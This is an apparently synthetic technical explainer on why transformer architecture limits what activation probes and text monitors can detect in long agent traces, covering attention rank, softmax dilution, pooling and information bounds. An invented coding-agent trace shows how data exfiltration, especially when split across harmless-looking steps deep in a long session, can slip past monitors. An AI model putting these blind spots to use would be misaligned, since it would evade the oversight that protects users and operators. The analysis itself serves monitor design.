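# How Transformer Architecture Limits What Activation Monitors Can See in Long Contexts

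## What does a monitor read when it reads a model's activations?

An activation monitor is a small classifier that runs alongside a large language model, reads some of the numbers the model computes, and raises an alarm when they show signs of harm. AI companies use such monitors mainly against misuse. For example, Google DeepMind runs them on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyber-attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulties of developing them. The main alternative is a text monitor, a second language model that reads and judges the transcript.

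Both kinds of monitor now have to process very long inputs. Many language models work as agents. A coding agent, for example, reads files, runs commands and responds to the results, sometimes for hours. The full record of such a session, called the agent trace, can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). An activation monitor can detect only what the model's activations contain, and the transformer architecture, which almost all of these models use, limits that in several ways.

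### One token's way through the model

Suppose the model has just reached the token "south" at position *i* of a long text. It looks the token up in a table, the embedding matrix, and gets back a vector of *d* numbers, where *d* is the width of the model. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformer, built for translation, with a width of 512. Beam, a recent model from Reflection AI, has a width of 5,120.

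The vector then passes through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. Each layer computes two further vectors and adds them to the one it received. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the step for layer *l* as

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{\,l-1} + \sum_{h} \text{Attn}_i^{\,l,h}, \qquad x_i^{\,l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^{\,l}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

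The first sum runs over the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens. FFN is the feed-forward network, which expands the vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original design), applies a simple non-linear function to each number, and shrinks the result back to width *d*. It processes each position separately, so it can only transform information that is already at that position.

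Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any point, the stream equals the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. For monitoring, an activation is this vector at one position after one layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

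### Attention heads, and why they are small

Attention heads do all the moving of information between positions. Each head has four learned matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, turn a residual-stream vector into a query, a key and a value, and the fourth, $W_O$, turns the result back into a vector of full width. For the token at position *i*, one head computes

$$a_{i,j} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{Attn}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\; x_j W_V W_O$$

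The head compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. Softmax turns these comparisons into positive weights that sum to one. The head then uses the weights to average the tokens' values and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. Queries and keys determine which tokens the head takes information from, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it takes and how it represents that information in the residual stream.

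Queries, keys and values all have length $d_h$, the head dimension. Elhage and colleagues give 64 or 128 as common values, while the residual stream can have tens of thousands of dimensions in large models. $W_V$ therefore reduces the whole vector to perhaps 128 numbers before $W_O$ expands it again. The product of the two matrices is $d \times d$ but has rank at most $d_h$, so the head can copy information from at most $d_h$ independent directions of the stream and doesn't copy anything outside them.

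Heads are small because the model's width is divided among them. Each head produces one set of weights and therefore one average, and Vaswani and colleagues wanted the model to attend to different positions for different purposes at the same time. They split the width of 512 among eight heads of 64 each, which takes about as much computation as a single head of full width. The mathematics allows other splits, so narrow heads are a design convention. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models of 3 billion parameters with 32 heads of 128 numbers, 16 of 256 or 8 of 512. The models used practically the same compute and memory, and those with wider heads retrieved facts from long contexts better.

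### Activations look only backwards

The sum in the attention formula stops at *i* because a mask blocks every later position. An activation therefore depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. Adding a new token doesn't change the earlier activations, so the model can store the earlier tokens' keys and values in a KV cache and reuse them.

The cache is large. With *L* layers, *H* heads and *T* tokens, it holds $2 \times L \times H \times T \times d_h$ numbers. *Stateful KV Cache Management for LLMs* (2025) calculates that 2,048 tokens take about 1 GiB in Llama 2 7B, an older open model with 32 layers and 32 heads of dimension $d_h = 128$. At that rate, a context of 126,000 tokens would fill more than 60 GiB, so newer designs shrink the cache. In the models of Tokui and colleagues, groups of four heads share keys and values, and three out of four layers attend only to the last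 512 tokens. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with a million-token window that uses ordinary attention in only one out of four layers and a linear form that needs less memory in the rest.

The activation at an early token doesn't change when later tokens arrive. If an agent saves a password at token 10,000 and misuses it at token 150,000, the activation at token 10,000 is the same as it would have been if the agent had never misused it. A fact from early in the session can also be in the model's cache, where every later attention head can read it, but absent from the activation the monitor reads. Llama 2 7B stores 262,144 numbers in its cache for each token, while one activation has 4,096.

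### A linear probe and its errors

The simplest activation monitor is a linear probe. It takes an activation $x_j$ and computes

$$p_j = \sigma(w \cdot x_j + b)$$

where $w$ is a learned vector of the same length as the activation, $b$ is a learned number, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Developers fit $w$ and $b$ on activations from texts that they have already labelled harmful or harmless. The probe raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. In geometric terms, $w$ is a direction, and the probe measures how far the activation points along it. It can therefore detect only what has linear accessibility, that is, what a single weighted sum can read off. (Models also store more features in an activation than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition, so a probe picks up some interference from other features.)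 To judge a whole text, the probe must also combine its readings at many tokens into one score. The rule for doing so is its pooling, and the plainest version takes the mean.

Reading $x_j$ with a probe takes very little extra computation, because the monitored model has computed $x_j$ anyway. For Beam, a linear probe would need 5,121 learned numbers and about ten thousand arithmetic operations per token. A text monitor has to run its own network over the transcript. If that network were as large as Beam, which uses 23 billion parameters for each token, it would need about 46 billion operations per token. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, measured savings of the same order, with probes using about a millionth of the computation of comparable text monitors. Probes in actual use are larger than linear probes and do add some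 overhead. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, attached a probe with 349,697 parameters to Beam. With 64 simultaneous users, it slowed the model's output by 4.8% when it shared the model's processors and by 0.6% when it had its own processor.

A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it doesn't flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so neither rate means much without the other. When Alfano and colleagues set the probe on Beam to flag up to 5% of harmless traces in their calibration data, it missed 6.9% of the harmful passages in test traces. It missed 35% when they allowed only 1%. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe missed 57% of cases at a false alarm rate of 1%. Even that rate is high when harm is rare. If ten sessions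 in 100,000 are harmful, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate produces about 1,000 false alarms and at most ten true ones. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss when they chose their thresholds.

### How much there is to read

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their own work. It recorded how much earlier context the model read from its cache at each step. A step is one call to the model and the tool calls the model then makes.

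| Earlier context per step | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 126,000 tokens | 116,000 tokens |
| 90th percentile | 467,000 tokens | 202,000 tokens |
| 99th percentile | 918,000 tokens | 231,000 tokens |

The count is of steps, so long sessions weigh heavily in it. Half of all sessions contained at most one user request, but agents do most of their work in the long ones. In about a tenth of sessions, the context came near its limit and the software replaced the history with a summary. After that, the model could no longer attend to the original tokens.

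In a model with a width of 5,120, a context of 126,000 tokens produces about 645 million numbers at a single layer. The activation at the current token has 5,120 of them, and each attention head that feeds it passes on what fits into about a hundred numbers. This doesn't prove that a monitor must fail, because a monitor needs only one bit, harmful or harmless, and the model may well have computed that bit in its own processing. But the counts do show how many chances there are for that bit to be lost.

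### Four stages at which a fact can be lost

In an invented trace, an engineer asks a coding agent to speed up a nightly billing export and mentions that customer data must stay private. The project has two storage folders, north and south. Around token 60,000, the agent opens a configuration file that shows south is open to the public internet. It then debugs other things until token 140,000, when it runs a dozen-token command that copies the customer table to south. The session ends at token 200,000.

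Information can first be lost when attention moves it between tokens. The command's tokens mention only a table and a folder, which is routine for a coding agent. The line that makes the copy harmful is in a configuration file 80,000 tokens earlier, and its content reaches the command's activations only if some attention head gives the line enough weight and has room for the content. The model may produce a correct command without retrieving that content. The activations at the command would then be the same if north were the public folder, and no probe that reads them, however elaborate, could tell the two situations apart. This limit comes from the model, and the fact remains in the KV cache and the text.

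Even if a head does bring the fact forward, the activation may hold it in a form that the probe cannot use. Let $u$ be +1 if the command names south and −1 if it names north, and let $v$ be +1 if south is the public folder and −1 if north is. The copy is harmful when $u$ and $v$ are equal. If the activation stores $u$ and $v$ along two separate directions and nothing about whether they match, a linear probe computes $\alpha u + \beta v + b$ before the squeeze. The two harmful cases score $\alpha+\beta+b$ and $-\alpha-\beta+b$, which average to $b$. The two harmless cases score $\alpha-\beta+b$ and $-\alpha+\beta+b$, which also average to $b$. Since these averages are equal, no threshold can have both harmful cases above it and both harmless cases below. The activation still contains the information needed to separate them, and a probe with one non-linear layer could recover it.

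Pooling, which combines the scores for individual tokens into one, can also hide a signal. Suppose the probe correctly gives each of the command's twelve tokens a raw score of 10, and its scores average zero over the rest of the session. The mean over 200,000 tokens is then 0.0006, too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Kramár and colleagues saw this happen with a linear probe that took the mean, which missed 14% of harmful requests in short prompts and 99% of those they had placed in very long ones. The fault was not in the model, and the scores for individual tokens may have been accurate. Taking the highest score instead of the mean would preserve the peak, but any one of the 200,000 tokens could then set off a false alarm.

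The last kind of loss needs a slightly different trace, in which the agent never copies the customer table. Instead it copies a list of postcodes to south at token 90,000, birth dates at 130,000 and purchase histories at 170,000, all in the same row order. Each copy looks harmless, but together they identify many of the customers. No single place in the trace contains the harm, so an attention head has nothing to fetch. An activation after the third copy could contain the combination if the model worked it out, but the model doesn't need to do so to predict the next token of a copy command. The monitor would then have to combine the steps itself. The probe on Beam can in principle do this because it updates a memory of 128 numbers at every token, but only if each step leaves something it can read. Kramár and colleagues built artificial conversations that begin innocently and turn malicious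 over several turns. The probe design they selected for further tests missed 26% of these, compared with 9% of short, direct attacks. A text monitor running on Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% of the multi-turn conversations, so reading the text directly reduced the problem but did not remove it.

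## How precisely can an attention head pick out earlier tokens?

In the billing trace, the command at token 140,000 is harmful because of a configuration line 80,000 tokens earlier. Attention can bring that line's content forward most directly if one head gives the line a large share of its weight. But the head's queries and keys are short vectors, which limits the patterns of weights it can produce. Softmax also divides a fixed total weight among all the tokens, so each additional token leaves less for the configuration line.

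### The low-rank bottleneck

For a text of *n* tokens, one head's scores form an $n \times n$ table $S$, with a row for each query and a column for each key:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad \log a_{ij} = S_{ij} - \log Z_i$$

Here $Z_i$ is the sum of exponentials by which softmax divides row *i*. Each query and key has only $d_h$ numbers, so $S$ has rank at most $d_h$. Subtracting $\log Z_i$ from every entry in row *i* raises the rank by at most one. The head can therefore produce only attention patterns whose logarithms form a table of rank at most $d_h + 1$.

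Such patterns are easy to find. Suppose every token should give 90% of its weight to a different target and divide the other 10% exactly equally among the rest. The logarithms then take one value at the targets and another value everywhere else, and a table like that has full rank *n*. An exact match needs a head dimension of at least $n-1$. (The mask that blocks later tokens doesn't remove the problem, because the same argument applies to the part of the table where the second half of the text attends to the first half.)

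Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) proved a general version in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*. If the head dimension is at least *n* and the token vectors are linearly independent, then for any pattern of positive weights, some $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce it. The proof chooses matrices that cancel out the token vectors, so the scores can take any values, and sets the scores to the logarithms of the desired weights. If the dimension is smaller than *n*, no matrices work for some inputs and patterns. Their counterexample has two tokens with one-number vectors, 1 and 0. The second token's query is zero whatever $W_Q$ is, so both its scores are zero and it must split its weight 50–50.

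They also looked for the effect in BERT, an older language model with a width of 1,024 that was trained mostly on sequences of 128 tokens. With 8 heads, each head had 128 dimensions, matching the sequence length. With 32 heads, each had 32 dimensions, and the score on a question-answering test fell slightly, from 90.9 to 90.5. To avoid this loss, they proposed making the head dimension equal to the sequence length, which is feasible for 128 tokens but not for 140,000.

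### Why a small head can still find one token

The theorem requires exact attention weights, including the tiny weights on irrelevant tokens. A head that only has to find its target needs far fewer dimensions, because those tiny weights can vary.

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) gives a simple construction in which each token's key is a random signature of $d_h$ numbers, each +1 or −1. A token that should attend to a particular target uses that target's signature as its query. Its dot product with the target is then exactly $d_h$, while its dot product with any other token is a sum of random signs, typically about $\sqrt{d_h}$ in size. With 128 dimensions, the target scores 128 and a typical other token scores between −11 and 11. Among 140,000 random signatures, the highest non-target score would be around 50. The dimension only needs to grow in proportion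 to the logarithm of the number of tokens to keep every non-target score below half the target's.

Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021), in *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*, proved a broader result for sparse patterns, in which each token attends to at most *k* others and at most *k* others attend to it. One fixed pair of matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can approximate every such pattern, given suitable input vectors for each, if the head dimension is at least a constant times $k^2 \log n$. The constant is large. For one target per token, and with each unwanted token allowed up to 15% of the target's weight, their formula gives about 3,400 dimensions for 512 tokens. But the dimension grows slowly with length, reaching only about 6,400 for 140,000 tokens. The formula also overestimates the dimension needed, since their algorithm produced a suitable pattern for 512 tokens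 with 300 dimensions.

The theorem guarantees only that suitable input vectors exist, and in a trained model the earlier layers have to produce them. The limit of 15% of the target's weight per unwanted token is also loose when there are many such tokens. If 511 tokens each had 15% of the target's weight, the target would have just over 1% of the total. To keep the target at half the total at any length, the limit per token has to shrink like $1/n$. The formula then grows with the cube of the logarithm, which is still slow. Rank is therefore a weak obstacle to finding one distinctive token, even in very long contexts.

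### Selecting several tokens at once

Harm sometimes depends on several earlier tokens, as with the three data sets copied in separate steps. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) studies a task called sparse averaging. Each token carries a data vector and a list of *q* positions, and its output must be the average of the data vectors at those positions. The lists are arbitrary, so the chosen tokens may have nothing in common.

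A single head can attend equally to $q$ listed positions if its dimension is about $q \log n$, or about $q$ if its numbers have unlimited precision. Each position's key is a corner of a many-sided shape in $d_h$ dimensions, and each query points to the face whose corners are the keys of the $q$ listed positions. Those keys all have the same high score, so softmax divides the weight equally among them.

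The lower bound comes from communication theory. Alice and Bob each have *q* bits and want to know whether there is a place where both have a 1. In the worst case, they have to exchange about *q* bits to find out. If a head could solve sparse averaging, they could use it to find the answer. Alice would write her bits into one token's list by choosing one of two positions for each bit, and Bob would write his into the data vectors, so that the average equals −1 exactly when no place has two 1s. Alice would only have to send Bob the query, which has $d_h$ numbers of *p* bits each. Since they have to exchange about *q* bits, $d_h \times p$ must be at least proportional to *q*.

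A count of bits gives a sense of scale. A query of 128 numbers with 16 bits each has 2,048 bits, roughly enough to specify 190 arbitrary positions out of 140,000. Real heads would manage fewer, since they don't use every bit pattern. But the restriction applies to arbitrary lists. If the relevant tokens share a feature, for example because they are all copies to the south folder, one direction in the keys can mark all of them, and a head can attend to thousands at once. The difficult case for a head is a set of tokens that belong together only because of a plan. (The same paper also treats the matching of pairs and triples, which concerns how facts combine.)

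### When the match depends on every direction

A random signature can be compressed because the head only has to tell tokens apart, but some tasks depend on exactly how similar two vectors are. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) studies the nearest-neighbour task: given a query *y* and candidates $x_j$, all unit vectors, return the candidate closest to *y*. Since $\|x_j - y\|^2 = 2 - 2\,x_j \cdot y$, the closest candidate is the one with the largest dot product. A single full-rank head can therefore use the dot product as its score, multiply it by a large constant so that softmax picks the top candidate, and copy that candidate, for any number of candidates.

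Low-rank heads do much worse, even with just two candidates. The right answer then depends on the sign of $(x_1 - x_2) \cdot y$, to which every direction contributes equally. A head of rank *r* computes its weights from only *r* directions of the candidates, so many heads have to combine their partial answers. To reach a squared error of $\varepsilon$ in *d* dimensions, one layer needs at least on the order of $(d/r)^{1/\varepsilon}$ heads, and halving the permitted error squares this minimum. The bound holds even if each head has unlimited precision and can use any function of its *r* directions in place of softmax.

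Adding a second, non-linear layer reduces the number of heads needed to a polynomial in the dimension, but this construction may not extend to long contexts. Amsel and colleagues conjecture that full rank is necessary there. In their experiments with standard multi-layer transformers, full-rank models learned the task easily, while low-rank models had difficulty learning it. Even splitting one full-rank head into two heads of half the rank made the results clearly worse.

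The result depends on inputs that spread evenly over all directions. Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*, tested another task with this property, in-context regression. The prompt contains random vectors $x_1, x_2, \dots$, each followed by the number $w \cdot x_i$ for a hidden vector *w*, and the model must predict the number for a new vector. They trained transformers of various sizes, each with six layers and eight heads. The models failed until the head dimension was nearly as large as the dimension of the input vectors, and were accurate above that point. They then replaced the product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ with structured matrices that have high rank but few parameters, and these beat standard attention at every compute budget.

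Processing text probably requires such full comparisons less often. A folder or variable name is distinctive, and a head can match it with a few dozen dimensions. Someone designing a monitor has more reason to worry about graded comparisons, such as whether a new request resembles an earlier refused one closely enough to count as the same request.

### Many small heads or a few large ones

Adler's account of capacity gives a reason why model developers prefer many small heads, even if larger ones are more precise. A layer has to store many learned relations, each pairing one kind of token with another kind that it should attend to. The token vectors have fewer dimensions than there are kinds of token, so they overlap, and the relations stored in one head interfere with each other. Dividing the same total number of key dimensions among more heads leaves fewer relations in each and reduces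 the interference, even if every token needs only one target. The total number of key dimensions has to grow roughly as the number of relations divided by the model's width, times a logarithm. By the rule that fitted Adler's simplified experiments, a layer with a width and total key dimension of 5,120 could store between one and two million relations among 100,000 kinds of token.

*The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different approach. It considers tasks in which a one-layer model must retrieve several features of a sequence, such as its largest and smallest numbers, and combine them. With at least one head per feature, a small network is enough. With fewer heads, very different sequences produce almost the same attention output, and the number of parameters the feed-forward network needs to tell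 them apart grows exponentially with sequence length.

These results favour many heads for making many separate lookups and a wide head for making one precise comparison. The most direct evidence on retrieval from long contexts is the experiment by Tokui and colleagues, whose models did better with fewer, wider heads when using the same resources. The lower bounds above all concern models with one layer or very few, so they don't prove that a model with dozens of layers must fail at any of these tasks.

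### How softmax dilutes attention

Suppose a head has scored the tokens correctly. The target's score is higher than that of each of the other $n-1$ tokens by an advantage $\Delta$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the target's exponential gives its weight:

$$a = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + (n-1)\,e^{s-\Delta}} = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

| Score advantage | 1,000 tokens | 140,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
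|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 96% | 14% | 2% |
| 15 | 99.97% | 96% | 77% |

An advantage of 10 makes the target 22,026 times as heavy as any single competitor. This gives the target about 96% of the weight against 999 equally scored competitors, but only about 2% against 999,999. To get half the weight, the target needs an advantage of $\ln(n-1)$, which is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens, 11.8 for 140,000 and 13.8 for a million. Each tenfold increase in length raises the required advantage by only about 2.3, but a trained head's advantage doesn't automatically grow to match.

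Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove a version for competitors with unequal scores. If *m* tokens score within $\Delta$ of the target, the target's weight is at most $1/(1 + m e^{-\Delta})$. Near-ties therefore reduce the target's weight more than length does. If ten similar lines each contain a token that scores within 1 of the target, the target's weight is at most 21%, however short the text is. Coding sessions contain many near-ties because an agent may open the same configuration file several times, and most of the file's lines look alike.

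An example with random signatures shows how this differs from the limit on rank. With 128 dimensions and the usual division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, the target's score is 11.3, while the other tokens' scores are scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Among 140,000 tokens, the target gets about 26% of the weight. Doubling all the head's queries raises this to more than 99.9% without adding dimensions, so the limit in this case is the size of the scores.

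### How much dilution real models show

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that in a transformer with a finite vocabulary and ordinary softmax attention over the whole text, attention scores stay within fixed bounds at any length. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by $\delta$, no token in a text of $n$ tokens can get a weight above $e^{\delta}/n$, so every weight must eventually shrink towards zero as the text grows. They also measured the spread of scores in two 2024 models, Gemma 2B and 7B, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The spread averaged 5.7 and 5.8 across heads, respectively. A head with a spread of 5.7 can give one token at most 7% of its weight among 4,000 tokens, and 0.2% among 140,000. But the sharpest head had a spread of 14.8 in the smaller model and 32.7 in the larger one,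 and at those spreads the theorem doesn't limit the weight one token can get at any text length in use today.

To measure the effect on a task, they trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. This exaggerates the problem for language models, which train on sequences far longer than 16 tokens. Bansal and colleagues tested pretrained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters by planting one bug in a code repository, or one error in a bank's transaction log. Accuracy fell steeply as they added surrounding text. Letting the models write out more reasoning first helped in short contexts but hardly at all in long ones. A reasoning token has to retrieve the bug or error through the same diluted attention before it can pass that information to later tokens.

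Dilution also affects text monitors. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guardrails, which are language models tuned to label text safe or unsafe, on unsafe passages hidden in harmless encyclopedia text. As the total length grew from about 250 to 32,768 words, the share of unsafe texts that the guardrails caught fell from 76% to 25%. When the filler was copies of the unsafe passage instead, the share fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the drop came from the harmless text rather than from length alone. In the six models examined closely, attention from the deciding token to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of three to five. The text grew by much more than that, so the heads did resist dilution, but the models' preference for "unsafe" over "safe" shrank as attention fell.

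The top 5% of heads accounted for 28% to 52% of the attention on the unsafe passage. Multiplying that attention by eight in the most selective heads raised the guardrails' detection rate by 6.4 percentage points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads had no benefit. This is good evidence that dilution causes some of the misses. It isn't the whole cause, because showing the models only the unsafe passage raised the detection rate by 22 points.

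### Scaling scores with length

The obvious remedy is to multiply all scores by a factor that grows with the context. If the factor is $\ln n$, a competitor's weight relative to the target becomes $e^{-\Delta \ln n} = n^{-\Delta}$, and the target's own weight is

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,n^{-\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the advantage before scaling. For a target with $\Delta$ above 1, the weight now approaches 100% as the text grows, and for one below 1 it approaches zero. At 140,000 tokens, an advantage of 1.2 gives 91% and an advantage of 0.8 gives 9%.

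In a simplified model of a whole transformer, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, found the same threshold at $\ln n$. All the token vectors collapse towards one direction if the factor is smaller, and each token attends only to itself if it is larger. Other analyses gave factors from $(\ln n)^{1/2}$ to $(\ln n)^2$. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain that these results differ because the right factor depends on how many competitors score close to the top, and each analysis had assumed a different number. *AdaRoPE* (2026) adds that heads with different tasks spread their attention differently as the text grows, so a single rule for all heads is a compromise.

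Slightly increasing attention scores can greatly improve retrieval from long texts. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 345 million parameters on texts of 8,192 tokens and tested them on longer ones. In the model with ordinary attention, the average entropy of the weights rose from 4.44 at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000, equivalent to spreading the weight evenly over 1,180 tokens instead of 85. The researchers then multiplied the queries by $1 + 0.1 \ln(p/8192)$ at positions *p* beyond the training length, without retraining. At 128,000 tokens, this raises scores by only 28%, yet retrieval of a single planted fact rose from 0% to 98%, and retrieval of one fact among similar decoys rose from 0% to 48%. Sharper attention did little for tracing a variable through a chain of assignments, which needs several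 linked lookups and reached only 6%.

Scaling of this kind is common in published designs. Chen, Lin and colleagues cite Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, and YaRN, a widely used method for extending a trained model to longer texts. YaRN also adjusts how the model encodes positions, and its scaling factor is $1 + 0.1 \ln s$, where *s* is the ratio of the new length to the original one. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) reports that most such extension methods apply one constant factor at every position, and that a factor that grows with position retrieves better. Some designs instead limit how many tokens compete. Tokui and colleagues' models have layers that attend only to the last 512 tokens, so a token there never has more than 511 competitors, but those layers cannot reach a line 80,000 tokens back. The makers of the leading closed models don't publish which remedies they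 use.

Other methods replace softmax itself. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) makes the function depend on context length, and models trained with it from the start handled long contexts better than those that switched later. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) uses α-entmax, which can give a token a weight of exactly zero. If *k* tokens score far enough above the rest, each keeps a weight of about $1/k$ at any context length.

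Sharpening attention doesn't help if the wrong token has the highest score. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) separates this failure from dilution by letting the head put all its weight on the top score. That removes dilution completely, but errors in the last digits of the scores remain, and when there are many tokens, those errors determine which one scores highest. Storing keys in fewer bits adds to these errors. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on recent open models, found that 60 to 120 keys shared each score level with an 8-bit cache.

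### Reading an attention pattern

Researchers who want to know whether the model used the configuration line often start with the attention weights on it, but a raw weight means little without the length of the context. The 2% and the 96% in the table above come from a head with exactly the same preference for its target. The ratio between the target's weight and a typical competitor's weight is $e^{\Delta}$ at any length, so it is a better measure of selection. *LongGuard* used a similar ratio to find its selective heads, dividing attention per token on the unsafe passage by attention per token on the filler.

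The target's information can also survive a small attention weight. The head outputs a weighted average of values, and if the competitors' values are unrelated to each other, they largely cancel out. The target's contribution then exceeds the remaining noise by a factor of about $e^{\Delta}/\sqrt{n-1}$. For an advantage of 10 among a million tokens, this factor is about 22, even though the target has only 2% of the weight. Later layers could in principle amplify such a signal. However, the values don't cancel if the competitors resemble each other, as lines of one configuration file do. The guardrail results also suggest that real models don't fully compensate.

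A head can attend sharply to the wrong line. If the vectors for two lines differ only in directions that $W_K$ discards, their keys are identical (apart from their positions), so a head may attend strongly to the line about the north folder when the one about the south folder is relevant. Hu and colleagues saw concentrated attention in the wrong place in sparse designs, where a selector ranks blocks of text and the head attends only to the highest-ranked few. In one such design, NSA, entropy hardly changed between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens, but the share of cases in which any layer ranked the block with the planted fact highest fell from 29% to 10%, and retrieval failed. In another design with similarly stable entropy, that share stayed near 98%.

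Finally, the fact that south is public may reach the command even if a head doesn't attend to the line at token 140,000. If the agent noted the fact at token 61,000, a later head can attend to that note, or to any other token whose activation contains the fact. A researcher would have to rule out every such route, through every layer and every token in between, before concluding from attention patterns that the fact never reached the command.

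## How much information can pass from an early part of the context to a later one?

A fact can reach the command by many routes, and nobody can follow all of them through a large trained model. Researchers in communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, avoid this problem by working out the minimum number of bits that must pass from one part of an input to another to answer a given question, whatever method is used. If a model passes fewer bits than the question requires, it must get some cases wrong.

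### Two people with half the input each

Suppose Alice has a list of 1,000 folders that shows which ones are public, and Bob has a command that copies a file to one of them and wants to know whether that folder is public. If Bob can send Alice the folder's number, which takes 10 bits, she can reply with one bit. If only Alice can send a message, it has to cover every folder Bob might have, which takes 1,000 bits. With 999 bits, there would be half as many messages as possible lists, so at least two lists would produce the same message. Bob couldn't tell those lists apart, and if they differed on his folder, his answer would be wrong for one of them.

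A transformer combines both situations. It computes its early activations before the later tokens exist, just as Alice writes her message without knowing which folder Bob wants. But a later token's query selects which early tokens to read, much as Bob does when he asks for a folder. The query helps only if the later token's activation already contains information about what to look for.

### An attention layer as a message of limited length

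Cut the context into an early part *E* and a later part, and take one position *t* in the later part. Let $r_j$ be the exponential of the score that a head gives token *j*, and let $v_j = x_j W_V$ be that token's value. Before $W_O$ expands it, the head's output is

$$y_t = \frac{\sum_{j \in E} r_j v_j \;+\; \sum_{j \notin E} r_j v_j}{\sum_{j \in E} r_j \;+\; \sum_{j \notin E} r_j}$$

The early part enters this formula only through its two sums, a vector of $d_h$ numbers in the numerator and a single number in the denominator. If each number has *p* bits, one head can bring at most $(d_h+1)p$ bits from the early part to position *t*, and a layer with *H* heads at most $H(d_h+1)p$. For 128 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers, this limit is 264,192 bits, or about 33 kilobytes, whether the early part has a thousand tokens or a million.

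This limit applies to one layer at one position. A model with 60 such layers can bring 60 of these messages to the same position, and every later token receives its own messages.

### The function composition theorem

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, used this count to prove that one attention layer cannot reliably combine two facts. Their prompt lists the mother of each of *n* people, then the profession of each of *n* people, and ends with a question such as "what is the profession of John's mother?" If the first list is a function *g* and the second is a function *f*, the answer is $f(g(x))$, where *x* is John.

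The proof divides the prompt among three people. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has the question. Grace and Faye may each send Xavier a message but cannot talk to each other. Grace's message costs nothing, so Xavier learns that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know this, and so her message has to work for any mother. If each of *n* people can have any of *n* professions, there are $n^n$ possible lists, and she needs $n \log_2 n$ bits to distinguish them. An attention layer gives her only $H(d+1)p$ bits, so it must fail on some prompts whenever

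$$H(d+1)\,p < n \log_2 n$$

In the theorem, *d* is the head dimension, because the proof counts the *d* numbers in one head's value output. The theorem's term for it, "embedding dimension", suggests the full width of the model. With 128 heads, a head dimension of 128 and 16-bit numbers, the left side is the 264,192 bits from above, and the bound takes effect at about *n* = 18,600. Using a full width of 16,384 for *d* would wrongly put the threshold at about 1.6 million.

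Just above the threshold, the guaranteed error rate is small. Peng and colleagues show that the layer errs on at least a fraction $R/(3n\log_2 n)$ of random lists and questions, where *R* is the number of missing bits. This lower bound is 2.5% for *n* = 20,000 and 19% for *n* = 40,000, and it never exceeds a third. At seven tokens per entry, two lists of 18,600 entries would take about 260,000 tokens. Some coding agents work with that much context, but it rarely consists of two huge tables of unrelated facts.

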